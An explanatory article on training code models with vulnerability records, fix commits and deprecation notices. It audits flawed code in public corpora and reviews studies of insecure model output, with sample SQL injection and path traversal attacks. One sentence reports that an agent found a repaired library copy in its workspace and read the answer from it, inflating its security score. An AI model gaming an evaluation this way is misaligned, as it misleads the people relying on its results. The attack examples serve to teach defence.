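# Using deprecation notices and vulnerability annotations as supervision for code models

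## What do these annotations record, and how can a model be trained on them?

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Companies and research groups train these models on large collections of public source code, some of which has faults that people have already found and documented. An annotation here is any record attached to code that bears on its quality or status. Security teams publish numbered entries for vulnerabilities, and package databases list the versions each one affects. Programmers describe their fixes in commit messages, library maintainers mark functions that developers should no longer call, and reviewers comment on proposed changes.

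Most training ignores deprecation notices and vulnerability annotations. They might serve as supervision that separates code worth imitating from code worth avoiding, since people have already done the hard work of judging it. How well this works depends largely on what the annotations contain, who wrote them and how precisely they identify the code.

### Next-token training

Code models acquire most of their ability by next-token training. Software cuts each file into tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a bracket. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce the loss

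L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and the sum runs over the whole file. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the text as written. Nothing else enters into it. There is no term for whether the code is safe, or current, or even runs.

Take a Python function that looks up a user's invoices in a database. Its first version builds the query by string formatting, and a later version uses placeholders:

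```python
# old version
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = '{user}' AND title = '{title}'")

# fixed version
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?", (user, title))
```

The old version pastes whatever the user typed into the text of the command. A title of `March` is harmless. But if the title is `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark closes the string early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everybody's invoices. This weakness is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, its entry in a public catalogue of weakness types, works through the same attack on a query built by joining strings. The fixed version uses a parameterised query, which is one of the remedies in the entry. It sends the values separately from the command, so the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain.

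Suppose a corpus holds four functions that are identical up to the point where the query begins. Three continue with the formatted string and one with the placeholders. If p is the probability that the model gives to the formatted string, the loss at that point is −3 log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 3/4. A perfectly trained model would therefore write the injectable query three times out of four. In real corpora the surrounding text differs from file to file and gives the model some clues (a project that uses placeholders elsewhere will probably use them here too), but the loss is still smallest when the model reproduces the mixture of the two forms found in the corpus.

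The record that one version of the code repaired another is usually in a vulnerability database or the repository's history, not in the file itself. A corpus that stores only the text of files therefore omits it.

### What each annotation records

The best-known annotation is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered public entry describing one vulnerability. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) writes the record. The CNA is very often the product's supplier and sometimes a research group, a coordinating body or a bug-bounty company. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give a CNA 72 hours to publish the record after it discloses the number. The record must contain at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English and a public reference.

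None of these gives a location in the code. In the CVE Program's record format, the affected source files and functions are optional fields, and the section on affected products has no field for a line number. If the invoice function belonged to a package called `ledger`, an adequate record might consist of an ID (say CVE-1900-0001, from a range the rules reserve for examples), the affected versions ("all versions before 2.4"), the type CWE-89, a one-sentence description, and a link that a person would have to follow to find the faulty line.

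Several of the rules matter to someone building a training set. CNAs should assign a number to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, so some records have no corrected version of the code. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, and the record need only name one of them, so copies of the invoice function in other projects can go unlisted. Deliberately vulnerable teaching code, such as the practice application WebGoat, gets no number, although it may contain the clearest examples of injection in the corpus. When a CNA cannot decide whether to assign a number, the CVE Program prefers that it assign one. CNAs can later mark a record as disputed or reject it, and a training set built from the earlier records will not reflect the change.

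The type in the record normally comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. The rules recommend a CWE type but don't require one, and since August 2026 they have let a CNA postpone the type or cause if it lacks the information at publication. A CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, so it helps in gathering many examples of that mistake. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 28,436 entries under CWE-89 in 2026. That count includes security advisories as well as CVE records, so it probably counts some flaws twice.

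A security advisory tells people who use a package about a vulnerability in it. Project maintainers write many advisories, and database staff add others. GitHub, which runs one of the larger databases, describes the core of an advisory as the range of released versions that have the vulnerability and the first version that fixes it. GitHub's staff check some advisories for validity and completeness, but it imports others automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database without checking them. Training data is worth labeling to show which advisories were checked.

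Many databases now share one format for advisories, the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) schema. *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (Chang and Catlin, 2023) reports that 18 software ecosystems had adopted it and 44,000 advisories used it. An advisory in this format identifies the affected code by package version or by git commit hash, which points to one exact change in a repository's history. Commit hashes are much more precise than version ranges. The sample advisory in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*, for example, concerns Buildah, a tool for building software containers, and its range runs from "0" to 1.25.0. That range covers every file in every release before the fix, and most of those files presumably have nothing wrong with them.

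That change is the fix commit, which a developer writes when repairing the code. It is the only one of these records that contains the code. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) describes a commit as having a time, an author and a message, and comparing it with its parent gives the old and new versions of a file. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched commit messages in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories, for CVE numbers and words such as "fix", "bug" and "patch" to find likely repairs. If any commit that modified a file looked like a fix, they labeled the old version buggy. Because git identifies a file version by a hash of its content, the label also applies to every exact copy of that version in any repository, but not to a copy that differs by even one space.

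The rule is easy to apply, but it can mislabel code. If a developer who repairs the invoice query also tidies up two other files in the same commit, the old versions of those files count as faulty too. How often such labels are wrong is a separate and large question.

A library's maintainers write deprecation notices when they want users to stop calling some function, typically when they release a new version. In Java, they place the annotation `@Deprecated` directly above the declaration of the class or method, and the compiler then warns people who use it. *JEP 277* (Marks, 2014), the proposal that gave the annotation its modern form, added the fields `since`, for the release in which the deprecation began, and `forRemoval`, for whether the maintainers intend to delete the function. Oracle's *Enhanced Deprecation* gives the example of `Thread.stop()`, a method for forcibly stopping a thread,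 which carries `@Deprecated(since="1.2")`. Rust has a similar marker, `#[deprecated]`, which according to Rust's *Attribute deprecated* takes an optional `since` and an optional `note`, such as "Use bar instead", and triggers a warning during compilation.

Traditionally, a deprecated Python function issues a `DeprecationWarning` at run time, when a program calls it. In *PEP 702*, Zijlstra (2022) proposed a deprecation marker that tools can read without running the code. Python adopted the marker in version 3.13, and it applies to classes, functions and methods.

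The reason for a deprecation, if given, is usually in the documentation's prose. Marks lists several possible reasons: the function is flawed beyond practical repair, invites errors, has a better successor, is obsolete, or was an experiment. He advises maintainers to explain the reason and the replacement in the documentation, because the reasons are too subtle to record in a field. A bare `@Deprecated` therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous functions from merely old-fashioned ones, and Marks says the Java marker had become so ambiguous that "nobody took it seriously".

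Training also requires linking each marker to the code that a model would imitate. The marker is on the function's declaration in the library, while the calls to that function are in thousands of other projects. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, made this link for eight Python libraries. They read the documentation and change logs by hand, listed each deprecated function with its replacement, and then searched public code for calls. Python programmers rename imports freely (`pandas` nearly always becomes `pd`), so they had to identify what each short name stood for and what type of object each method belonged to.

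Review comments are the earliest of these records, since a colleague writes them before the code enters the main project. The reviewer can attach a comment to a single line, which makes its location more precise than anything in a CVE record, but the comment has no type, severity or fixed form. "This is injectable, use a placeholder" would be an excellent label for the invoice query, but many comments are less informative. When Zijlstra (2023) submitted the code that added the new deprecation marker to Python, in *gh-104003*, one reviewer answered "LGTM", for "looks good to me".

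### Six uses for one repaired query

Annotations can be used at each stage of training a code model. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, covers data curation (choosing the text), then pre-training (long training on next-token prediction), supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code and a score determines which attempts to reinforce. The repaired invoice query can be used in six ways.

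The simplest method is to delete the old version during curation, which only requires an annotation that reliably identifies the bad file. But this wastes data. If the flawed query is one line in a 400-line file, deleting the file also removes the other 399 lines, along with an example that could teach the model what the mistake looks like.

Jahanshahi and Mockus prefer to replace the old version with the new one, which a program can do automatically wherever the history contains a later version. Where it cannot, they would exclude the old file or flag it as high risk. When the records are incomplete, as they always are, replacing a file does more good than deleting it. Suppose the curators find only two of the three injectable copies in the earlier corpus, which also has one fixed copy. Deleting those two leaves one injectable copy and one fixed copy, so the best value of p falls from 3/4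 to 1/2. Replacing them leaves one injectable copy and three fixed copies, so it falls to 1/4. However, a newer version also contains everything else the developers changed, including perhaps a new bug. Jahanshahi and Mockus note that it may not be the latest version either, so curators may have to repeat the process.

A third possibility is to keep both versions and tag them, which is a form of metadata conditioning. The curator might put the comment `# known flaw: CWE-89` above the old function and `# reviewed fix` above the new one. The loss stays the same, but the model learns the probability of the code given the tag. In the example, the single value of 3/4 splits into one near 1 after the warning and one near 0 after the other comment, and a user who wants safe code puts the second comment in the prompt. The difficulty is that most files in a corpus have no annotation, and a curator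 who marks them all as sound would label undiscovered flaws as good code.

The fix commit also permits training on the pair. In one form, the model receives the old function with an instruction to repair it and learns to produce the new one. In another it receives only the lines that precede the query, and training increases the difference

log p(fixed version | context) − log p(old version | context)

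so that the fixed version becomes more likely relative to the old one. Unlike the ordinary loss, this expression treats the two versions differently, and because they share most of their text, much of the pressure falls on the few tokens where they part. It also needs the cleanest data. If the commit renamed a variable as well, the model learns to prefer the new name just as eagerly.

Reinforcement learning does not need a reference solution. The model writes its own invoice function, a program runs it on a test, and the result determines the score, so the choice of test is crucial. The old and fixed versions return the same rows for the invoice called `March`, so they get the same reward. A request for `O'Reilly` can expose the flaw without being an attack, because the apostrophe makes the old version produce a broken command. The attack string from earlier separates the two versions most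 clearly, because the old one returns every invoice and the fixed one finds no match. A CVE record does not have to include such a test, so someone must write one or score the code with a static analyser (a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it) instead.

Finally, a model can train on the prose as it does on any other text. The record's description, the advisory's text, the commit message and a good review comment all explain what went wrong. MITRE's entry for CWE-89, for instance, explains something the two lines of code in the example don't show, which is that lists of forbidden characters fail because an attacker can target a field that has no quotation marks around it. Prose has the least demanding requirements of the six, since nobody needs to locate the faulty line. But it only gives the model statements about code, and a model that can recite the rule about placeholders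 may still write the formatted string.

### Late labels and relative labels

Vulnerability records and deprecation notices both mark code as something to avoid, but they relate to time differently, so they need different treatment.

Developers usually introduce vulnerabilities by accident, as GitHub observes, so the label comes only after someone discovers the flaw. Suppose a developer wrote the invoice query in 2018, a corpus builder copied it in 2020 and a researcher reported the injection vulnerability in 2022. The 2020 copy would have no annotation, even though the code was already vulnerable. A missing CVE record can mean that the code is sound or that nobody has looked, and the training data doesn't show which. However, a correct label also applies to earlier copies of the code, so curators can apply today's records to files of any age and catch more vulnerabilities by repeating this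 each year. They should be careful with dates, because the record format gives the day on which a CNA reserved the CVE number, with an explicit warning that this need not be the day of discovery.

A vulnerability annotation usually means the code was already flawed when it was written, but there are exceptions. The CVE Program allows CNAs to treat something as a new vulnerability because circumstances have changed, such as when faster computers make an old encryption method breakable. Such code was reasonable when it was written. This exception doesn't apply to injection or most ordinary programming mistakes.

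This arises with every deprecation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function for solving least-squares problems in PyTorch, a machine learning library. The maintainers deprecated `torch.gels()` in version 1.2, in August 2019, and told users to call `torch.lstsq()`. In version 1.9, in June 2021, they deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. A programmer who wrote `torch.lstsq()` in 2020 was following the maintainers' advice. That line became outdated because the recommendation changed, not because anyone found a fault in it. The newest name isn't right for everyone either. One function that Wang and colleagues collected checks that the installed PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0 before it calls `torch.linalg.lstsq()`.

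The label thus applies to a function over a range of versions, and a source file seldom shows which version its author had installed. That information may be in a separate configuration file, or may not be recorded at all. Ordinary programming tools have this problem too. When someone suggested a version field for Python's new marker, Zijlstra (2023) replied that it would confuse people, because the type checkers that would read the marker are not expected to know which version of a library is in use.

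This changes all six uses. A curator who deletes every call to `torch.lstsq()` removes code that is correct for people still running version 1.8, and replacing the calls may give those people code that doesn't run. A tag reading only "deprecated" is also wrong for version 1.8, so it needs the version, as in "deprecated since 1.9". A test that scores the model's answer must specify the installed version, because the same line can pass on one release and fail on a later one that no longer has the function.

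## How does code with known flaws reach models and come back out?

Corpus builders copy public code as it stands when they collect it, so a flawed file can enter a training set years after someone fixed another copy. Jahanshahi and Mockus measured how often this happened in The Stack v2, a public training set for code models from the BigCode Project, an open research collaboration. The full release has about 583 million distinct file versions. A smaller release has the 87 million left after BigCode removed near-duplicates and applied further filters.

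### Repairs that the corpus missed

The audit compared identifiers, so it didn't require reading the code. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the git hashes of the files from The Stack v2 in World of Code, which held over 26 billion file versions. For each version, they found the commit that created it and any commit that later changed it. If there was a later commit, the corpus had an outdated version. They searched the commit messages for keywords to identify the versions that were probably faulty.

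Most of the counts come from a sample of about 1 in 128. In the full release, 17.3% of files had a newer version, and fix commits had updated 17.3% of those (the two figures match by chance). Multiplying them gives about 3% of the corpus, or some 17 million files with a known repair. In the smaller release, the figures were 10.2% and 14.4%, or about 1.3 million files. The median date of the updates was June 2020 and the dataset appeared in 2024, so many of the repairs had been available for years.

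Few of the fixes concern documented vulnerabilities. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole of the smaller release and found 19,944 files with a later version whose commit message named a CVE, or about one in 4,400 of its 87,175,702 files. The messages named 6,947 different CVEs. Roughly 60 times as many files have some other kind of fix. Twenty thousand files could still supply a useful set of fix pairs, but deleting them all would leave 99.98% of the corpus unchanged.

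The count could be too high or too low. If a developer replaces a bundled library with a newer release and writes "update for CVE-1900-0001", every file that differs between the two releases counts as vulnerable, including the documentation. A developer who repairs a real vulnerability but writes only "check the file name" adds nothing to the CVE count. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of the commits that their wider search had flagged as fixes and judged that three were not clearly fixes, but that sample is too small to establish the error rate.

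About 58% of the files in the full release have no such history, because they never changed after their creation. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone uses this code, since programmers rarely get a first version right. If so, the annotations are concentrated in the code that people maintain, while a model also learns from a larger body of code that nobody has revisited.

Copying makes the records harder to apply. About 15% of the files in the full release appeared in more than one project. When maintainers fix a vulnerability in the original file, the copies keep it. Jahanshahi and Mockus call these orphan vulnerabilities, a term from earlier work with David Reid. Hashes still match exact copies, but project names are less reliable. For two thirds of the copied files, The Stack v2 named a different project from the one where the file first appeared, so a curator who looked up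 security advisories by project name would often search the wrong project.

### A file server with a 15-year-old flaw

One small program shows how far an orphan vulnerability can travel. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced a file server written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. The server receives a web address, finds the matching file in a folder and sends it back. Stripped down, it looks like this:

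```js
http.createServer((request, response) => {
  const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
  const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
  response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
}).listen(8080);
```

The flaw is in the third line. `path.join` appends the requested path to the server's own folder and then resolves any `..`, which means "go up one folder". If the server runs in `/home/myapp/` and somebody requests `../../etc/passwd`, the result is `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the folder the programmer meant to share. This weakness is called path traversal, or CWE-22. The program can also crash if an attacker requests an endless file such as `/dev/urandom`, because it tries to load the whole file into memory before sending anything.

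The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010, when a developer called ryanflorence posted *Node.JS static file web server* on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of code. It received 543 stars and was copied 204 times. One commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and a different developer then tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018 a commenter described the attack almost exactly, using a request for `/../../../etc/shadow`. Someone replied in March 2020, "I guess you're not familiar with how path.join works".

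The sceptics were wrong, but they had some reason for their confidence. Suppose a tester types `http://localhost:8888/../../etc/passwd` into a browser. The browser removes the `../` parts before sending the address, so the server receives a request for `/etc/passwd`. It looks for that file inside its own folder, doesn't find it and returns "404 Not Found", so it seems to the tester that the server has blocked the attack. The command-line program curl also removes the `../` parts unless the user adds the option `--path-as-is`. An attacker can send them unchanged. Akhoundali eventually posted a working attack under the gist, using that option, and suggested that most people had missed the problem because their tools had changed the address.

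Deprecation went very differently in the same comment thread. The gist calls `path.exists`, which Node.js had since renamed `fs.exists`, and at least seven commenters pointed this out. People who ran the code on a newer version noticed because they got an error at once. In 2021 another commenter reported that `fs.exists` was deprecated too. In June 2016 someone posted a corrected copy with the words "Fixed the whole code". It had the new function name and a missing comma but kept the vulnerable line, so a search for the word "fix" would wrongly identify it as the good version.

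The pattern spread from Gist and similar pages to places where programmers go to learn. Mozilla's documentation for web developers had a vulnerable version in 2015. Contributors fixed it in 2022, but the vulnerable version had already reached Stack Overflow in late 2015. That Stack Overflow page has had more than 758,000 views, and its code was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper. They also found the pattern in several Node.js courses.

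To count the projects affected, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the function names in the pattern and collected 40,546 projects. The static analyser Semgrep flagged 8,397 files. The researchers then tried to start each flagged program in an isolated container. They placed a marked file outside the folder the program was supposed to serve and requested that file. Of the 4,489 programs that started, 1,756 returned it. This test should produce few false alarms, but it misses programs that don't start automatically. When the researchers ran the 30 most popular of those by hand, nine were vulnerable. They did not test forks, and the most popular project in the dataset had over 5,200 of them.

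Only 63 of the 464 projects that received full details and a patch fixed the flaw. The original discovery led to two CVE numbers, for two prominent projects. In a training set built from those two records, only those projects would be labeled, and the other 1,754 would appear as ordinary code. Other databases add little. For example, GitLab's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory ('Path Traversal')* covers the same kind of flaw in a separate package, `http-server-node`, but lists all versions as vulnerable, so it provides no fixed version to pair with the vulnerable code.

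### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a static file server without third-party libraries, and attacked the results. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable, and 42 were still vulnerable after the chatbots were asked in the same conversation to make them secure. In a separate round that asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable.

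Asking for security helped more as a second step than as part of the first request. Perhaps a chatbot finds faults more easily in existing code, although the experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference. The ban on libraries also matters, because the chatbots had to write the path checking that a web framework would normally do.

The figure of 76 in 80 describes chatbots that are at least two years out of date. The study names GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and Copilot in the "balanced", "creative" and "precise" modes that Microsoft offered in 2023 and 2024. Cyber Security News also lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

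### How models do in 2026

The closest recent match is a Python task in Rashidi's *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), which was to serve a file by name from a directory. Rashidi gave nine open-weight models this and other tasks that people had asked about on Stack Overflow. Of 12 programs, eight contained a safe way of joining the paths and five contained a risky one, so at least one had both. Five in 12 is better than 76 failures in 80, but the comparison is loose because Rashidi searched the text for patterns instead of attacking the programs, used a different programming language, and did not tell the models to avoid libraries.

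Rashidi scored answers to 31 tasks by taking the share of secure patterns present and subtracting the share of insecure ones. The models averaged 0.40, and the human answers from Stack Overflow averaged 0.12. The models nearly always used placeholders in database queries, so the injectable invoice query is no longer typical of what they write. Many of the human answers are old, and Rashidi thinks the models have absorbed more recent advice.

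General tests give very different pass rates, mostly because their tasks differ. Veracode, a security company, has tested more than 100 models on tasks where a model could introduce a common vulnerability. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the summer's models, at 68%. By October newer models had overtaken it, and *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) ranked Claude and GPT-6 at the top. The average includes many weak models, so it can stay flat while the best ones improve.

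BaxBench is a stricter test because it asks for a complete web backend, checks that it works and then runs real attacks on it. In the original results, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three small runs in which the request didn't mention security. Together, they produced 73 working backends, of which 51 (70%) withstood every attack.

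Models have done worst when working inside existing projects. Endor Labs, another security company, used 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 produced working code in 68.7% of them and code that was also secure in 8.4%. Newer agents may do better, but their scores may be inflated. In one case, Endor Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had located a repaired copy of the library in its workspace and read the answer from it.

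*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and still found path traversal flaws repeatedly in programs that worked as requested. The review counts a program as secure only if it also works, because a program that doesn't run would resist every attack.

### Copying or the obvious solution?

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable snippet has "contaminated" the chatbots. The snippet did appear in many places from which companies gather training data, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the vulnerable server is the first thing anyone would write. The task is to take a path from the request, append it to a folder's path and read the file. Each step needs one function call, and nothing in the task suggests a fourth step. Some of the 1,756 projects may contain the pattern for the same reason.

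The two explanations call for different uses of annotations. If a model copies flawed code, removing or replacing the labeled files takes away its source. If it leaves out a check, deleting bad examples won't teach it to add one, so it needs examples or rewards that do.

Rashidi's repair test favours the second explanation. Given short programs with known flaws, the models repaired SQL injection in 27 of 28 attempts but path traversal in Python in only two of seven. The SQL repair replaces one familiar form of query with another, while the path traversal repair adds a missing check to the server, such as rejecting any request that contains two dots. The numbers are small, and a sound repair counted as a failure if it lacked the pattern that Rashidi expected. Still, Rashidi saw the same difference when models wrote new code. They did well where a well-known library call gives protection and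 poorly where the code needed to guard against a threat that nobody had mentioned.

Models often leave out defences that they can write when prompted. Akhoundali and colleagues had GPT-4 write patches for the vulnerable projects, with a prompt that specified what to block and how. It produced 1,600 patches that passed their checks, with up to 20 tries allowed for each. In the BaxBench runs in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 49 of 58 working backends (84%) withstood the attacks when the request included reminders matched to them, compared with 70% without reminders.

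In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models recognize secure code. They showed models functions from CVE fix commits, before and after the repair, and asked which version they preferred, without mentioning security. On C and C++ code, GLM-5 chose the repaired version 88% of the time and GPT-5.4 87%, while Mistral Large 2512 scored 48%, about the same as guessing. Telling the models to pick the more secure version raised the average by only two percentage points. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the repairs were public and a model may have seen them in training. A repair also often adds a visible check, a hint that a model doesn't get when it writes code from scratch.

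Yet copying does happen, even in the strongest models. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's implementation from memory, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word reproductions of the six. Kimi K3 implemented everything in the specification but left out defences that the specification did not mention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote its own code, with gaps in basic protection. Whether a flaw is copied therefore depends on the model, and probably also on how well known the original code is.

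Incidental details could help show whether a model's file server code comes from the gist. The gist has a default port of 8888, an outdated call to `path.exists` and an unusual start-up message with an arrow in it. A model that reproduced those details would almost certainly be drawing on the gist or code derived from it. A call to `path.join` alone isn't evidence either way. To answer the question more generally, researchers have to change the code in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its output changes too.

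### Generated code returns to the corpus

A good deal of generated code ends up in repositories, where the next corpus builder may collect it. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe code models as a new kind of software supply chain, which in effect copies code together with its bugs while hiding where it came from. They cite GitHub's figure that in 2023 Copilot produced an average of 46% of its users' code. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that AI now writes half of all code. Trent more cautiously puts it at about half of the committed code in many organisations. Much of that code is private and will never reach a public corpus. The share in public repositories matters more here, and it could be quite different.

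A simple calculation shows what the loop can do. Suppose models write a share g of new code, a fraction m of their database queries is injectable, and the fraction for human programmers is h. The injectable fraction of all new queries is then

f = g·m + (1 − g)·h

Suppose a model exactly reproduces the flaw rate of the earlier corpus, where three queries in four were injectable, so m = 3/4. Programmers have meanwhile improved to h = 1/4. If the model and the programmers each write half of the new code, its flaw rate is f = 1/2. A second model trained only on that new code has m = 1/2, which gives f = 3/8 in the next round, and f keeps falling towards 1/4. The loop delays the effect of the programmers' improvement, but it doesn't raise the flaw rate above that of the original corpus. That would require models to write worse code than the corpus they learned from. If models write better code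 than people do, the loop reduces the share of flawed code in the corpus.

Generated code can make some flaws rarer in the next corpus and others more common. Going by Rashidi's comparison, it should reduce the share of injectable queries and weak password hashing. But the models wrote a client secret, the password an application uses to identify itself, directly into 36% of the login programs, while none of the human answers did. The models were filling in every blank in the program. If developers publish such code unchanged, the next corpus will contain more examples of this mistake.

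Flaws can also spread by a faster route that needs no new training. A coding agent reads the files around its task before it writes, so flaws in those files, including orphan vulnerabilities, can lead it to add similar ones to the repository. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) measured this effect with GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote backend code with and without existing code around it, three times per condition. Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests, and secure neighbouring code raised it. When there was no existing code, a general instruction to follow good security practice also made a substantial difference for all three agents.

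Counting the CVEs that come from generated code is difficult. A CVE record need not state who or what wrote the faulty line, so an investigator has to find the commit that introduced it and look for signs of a model, such as a coding assistant listed as co-author. Code pasted from a chat window leaves no such sign, so a count based on these signs will tend to be too low. Coding style provides some evidence of whether a model wrote the code. Rashidi trained a classifier that separated model code from human code with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing "model", but it did not transfer reliably from one programming language to another.

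Regenerated code also loses its annotations. If a chatbot writes the file server with different variable names, git gives the file a new hash, and its history begins when the developer commits it. Nothing links it to the gist, whose comments still contain the warnings and the working attack.

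## Does insecure training code cause insecure output?

Insecure training code can cause insecure output, at least in small models. A small model wrote more flawed code when researchers added flawed code to its training data, and less when they removed some. The evidence for the largest commercial models is much weaker, because outside researchers can't see or change their training data.

Studies of this question use three kinds of evidence. Some compare a model's output with public code and look for a resemblance. Others retrain a model on altered data and compare the results. A third group uses data attribution, which relies on the mathematics of training to estimate how much each example contributed to a given output. Retraining is the most convincing because it changes the suspected cause directly.

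### Output that resembles public code

*Broken by Default* (2026) infers a training-data effect from a mistake that models make consistently in C, where programs have to request memory explicitly:

```c
int *items = malloc(count * sizeof(int));
```

If `count` is large enough, the product exceeds the largest number the computer can store and wraps around to a small one. The program then allocates too little memory for its data. A careful programmer checks `count` first, but this check is missing from most C code on the internet, and it was missing from the models' code too. Telling the models to write secure code made no measurable difference on these tasks.

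As with the file server, the models could be copying or just writing the obvious solution. *Broken by Default* suggests that models have learned to treat the unguarded version as correct. That fits poorly with the paper's own review test, in which five models detected 70 of 89 flaws in generated code, including flaws of other kinds. The models therefore often recognized a problem they had failed to prevent.

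*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) makes a similar inference about code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. It found a strong correlation between smells in generated code and in human code, and infers that the training data caused the smells in generated code. But the correlation may also arise because complicated tasks lead both people and models to write complicated functions.

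Exact matches to known bugs are stronger evidence. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked models to complete code where programmers had once made a mistake. Among GPT-4o's completions that matched or nearly matched the old bug, 82.61% were identical to it, compared with 15% for the much smaller Gemma 7B. The study describes these as copies from the training data. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, and a model can easily produce a short bug, such as `<` in place of `<=`, without having seen that line.

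Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, avoided this problem by testing models whose training data is largely public. They took 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects, each fixed by changing a single statement, and checked whether The Stack v2 contained the faulty version, the fixed version, both or neither. For this they used a compact index that stores fingerprints of 50-character stretches of the corpus. Since the two versions are nearly identical, a stretch that doesn't include the changed characters will match both, so the most informative cases are those where only one version matched. Only the faulty version was in the corpus for 1,109 pairs, and only the fixed version for 2,335.

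The main test used StarCoder2, which BigCode trained on The Stack v2. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave it the code leading up to each bug and compared the probabilities it assigned to the buggy and fixed versions. By average probability per token (the geometric mean), the 7-billion-parameter model favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when the corpus had only the fix, 57% when it had neither version, 51% when it had both and 44% when it had only the bug. One would expect this order if exposure to a version in training made the model favour it. But the result depends on the measure. When the comparison used each version's least probable token, the model favoured the fix in all four groups.

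When the models wrote the line themselves, they wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group. The bug rate was highest when the corpus contained only the bug and lowest when it contained neither version. These were natural mistakes that programmers had already made, and exposure to them seems to add to a tendency that exists without it.

Bugs in the bug-only group had also survived longer, for 14,152 commits on average, three times as many as those in the group with neither version. Bugs that programmers overlook for that long may be ones a model would write even without seeing them in training.

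### Retraining without the flagged code

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) changed the training data itself. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack, each paired with its English description.

Semgrep, running 686 rules, flagged 219,723 of these functions, or 4.98%. Another 37,253 contained syntax errors. Improta and colleagues removed both groups and fine-tuned a second copy of the starting model on the remaining 4,156,154 functions. They then had both models write functions for the same 551,641 held-out descriptions.

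Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on the full data and 2.16% of those from the model trained on the filtered data. Filtering had little effect on whether the code worked. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests, the two models scored 0.51 and 0.50, a difference of one or two problems. The starting model scored 0.39.

In one example, the description specified a hashed column based on a vehicle's listing number. The first model used MD5, a hash algorithm that is no longer safe for digital signatures, and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep flagged only the MD5 version. Whether MD5 does any harm here depends on the column's purpose, which the description doesn't include.

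Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which they interpret as six times higher odds of a low-quality function from the first model. This sounds larger than the difference between the two percentages. The odds are the share of flagged functions divided by the share of unflagged ones:

full data: 0.0585 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.062
filtered data: 0.0216 / 0.9784 ≈ 0.022

The first figure is about 2.8 times the second. The figure of 6.37 comes from McNemar's test, which ignores every description on which the two models had the same result. It is the number of descriptions where Semgrep flagged only the first model's function, divided by the number where it flagged only the second's. Those numbers, calculated from the published percentages, are roughly 24,100 and 3,800. Semgrep flagged both functions for another 8,100 or so descriptions, which count towards the overall odds but not towards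 the 6.37. The overall percentages are therefore the better measure of how much less flagged code the second model writes.

### Security improved less than the total

Most of the flagged code had nothing to do with security. In the training data, more than half of the issues concerned good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Only about 20% of the flagged functions had a security issue. Improta and colleagues give the total number of issues in each model's output and the percentage of each type, and multiplying these gives approximate counts:

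| Type of issue | Starting model | Full data | Filtered data | Change from full to filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
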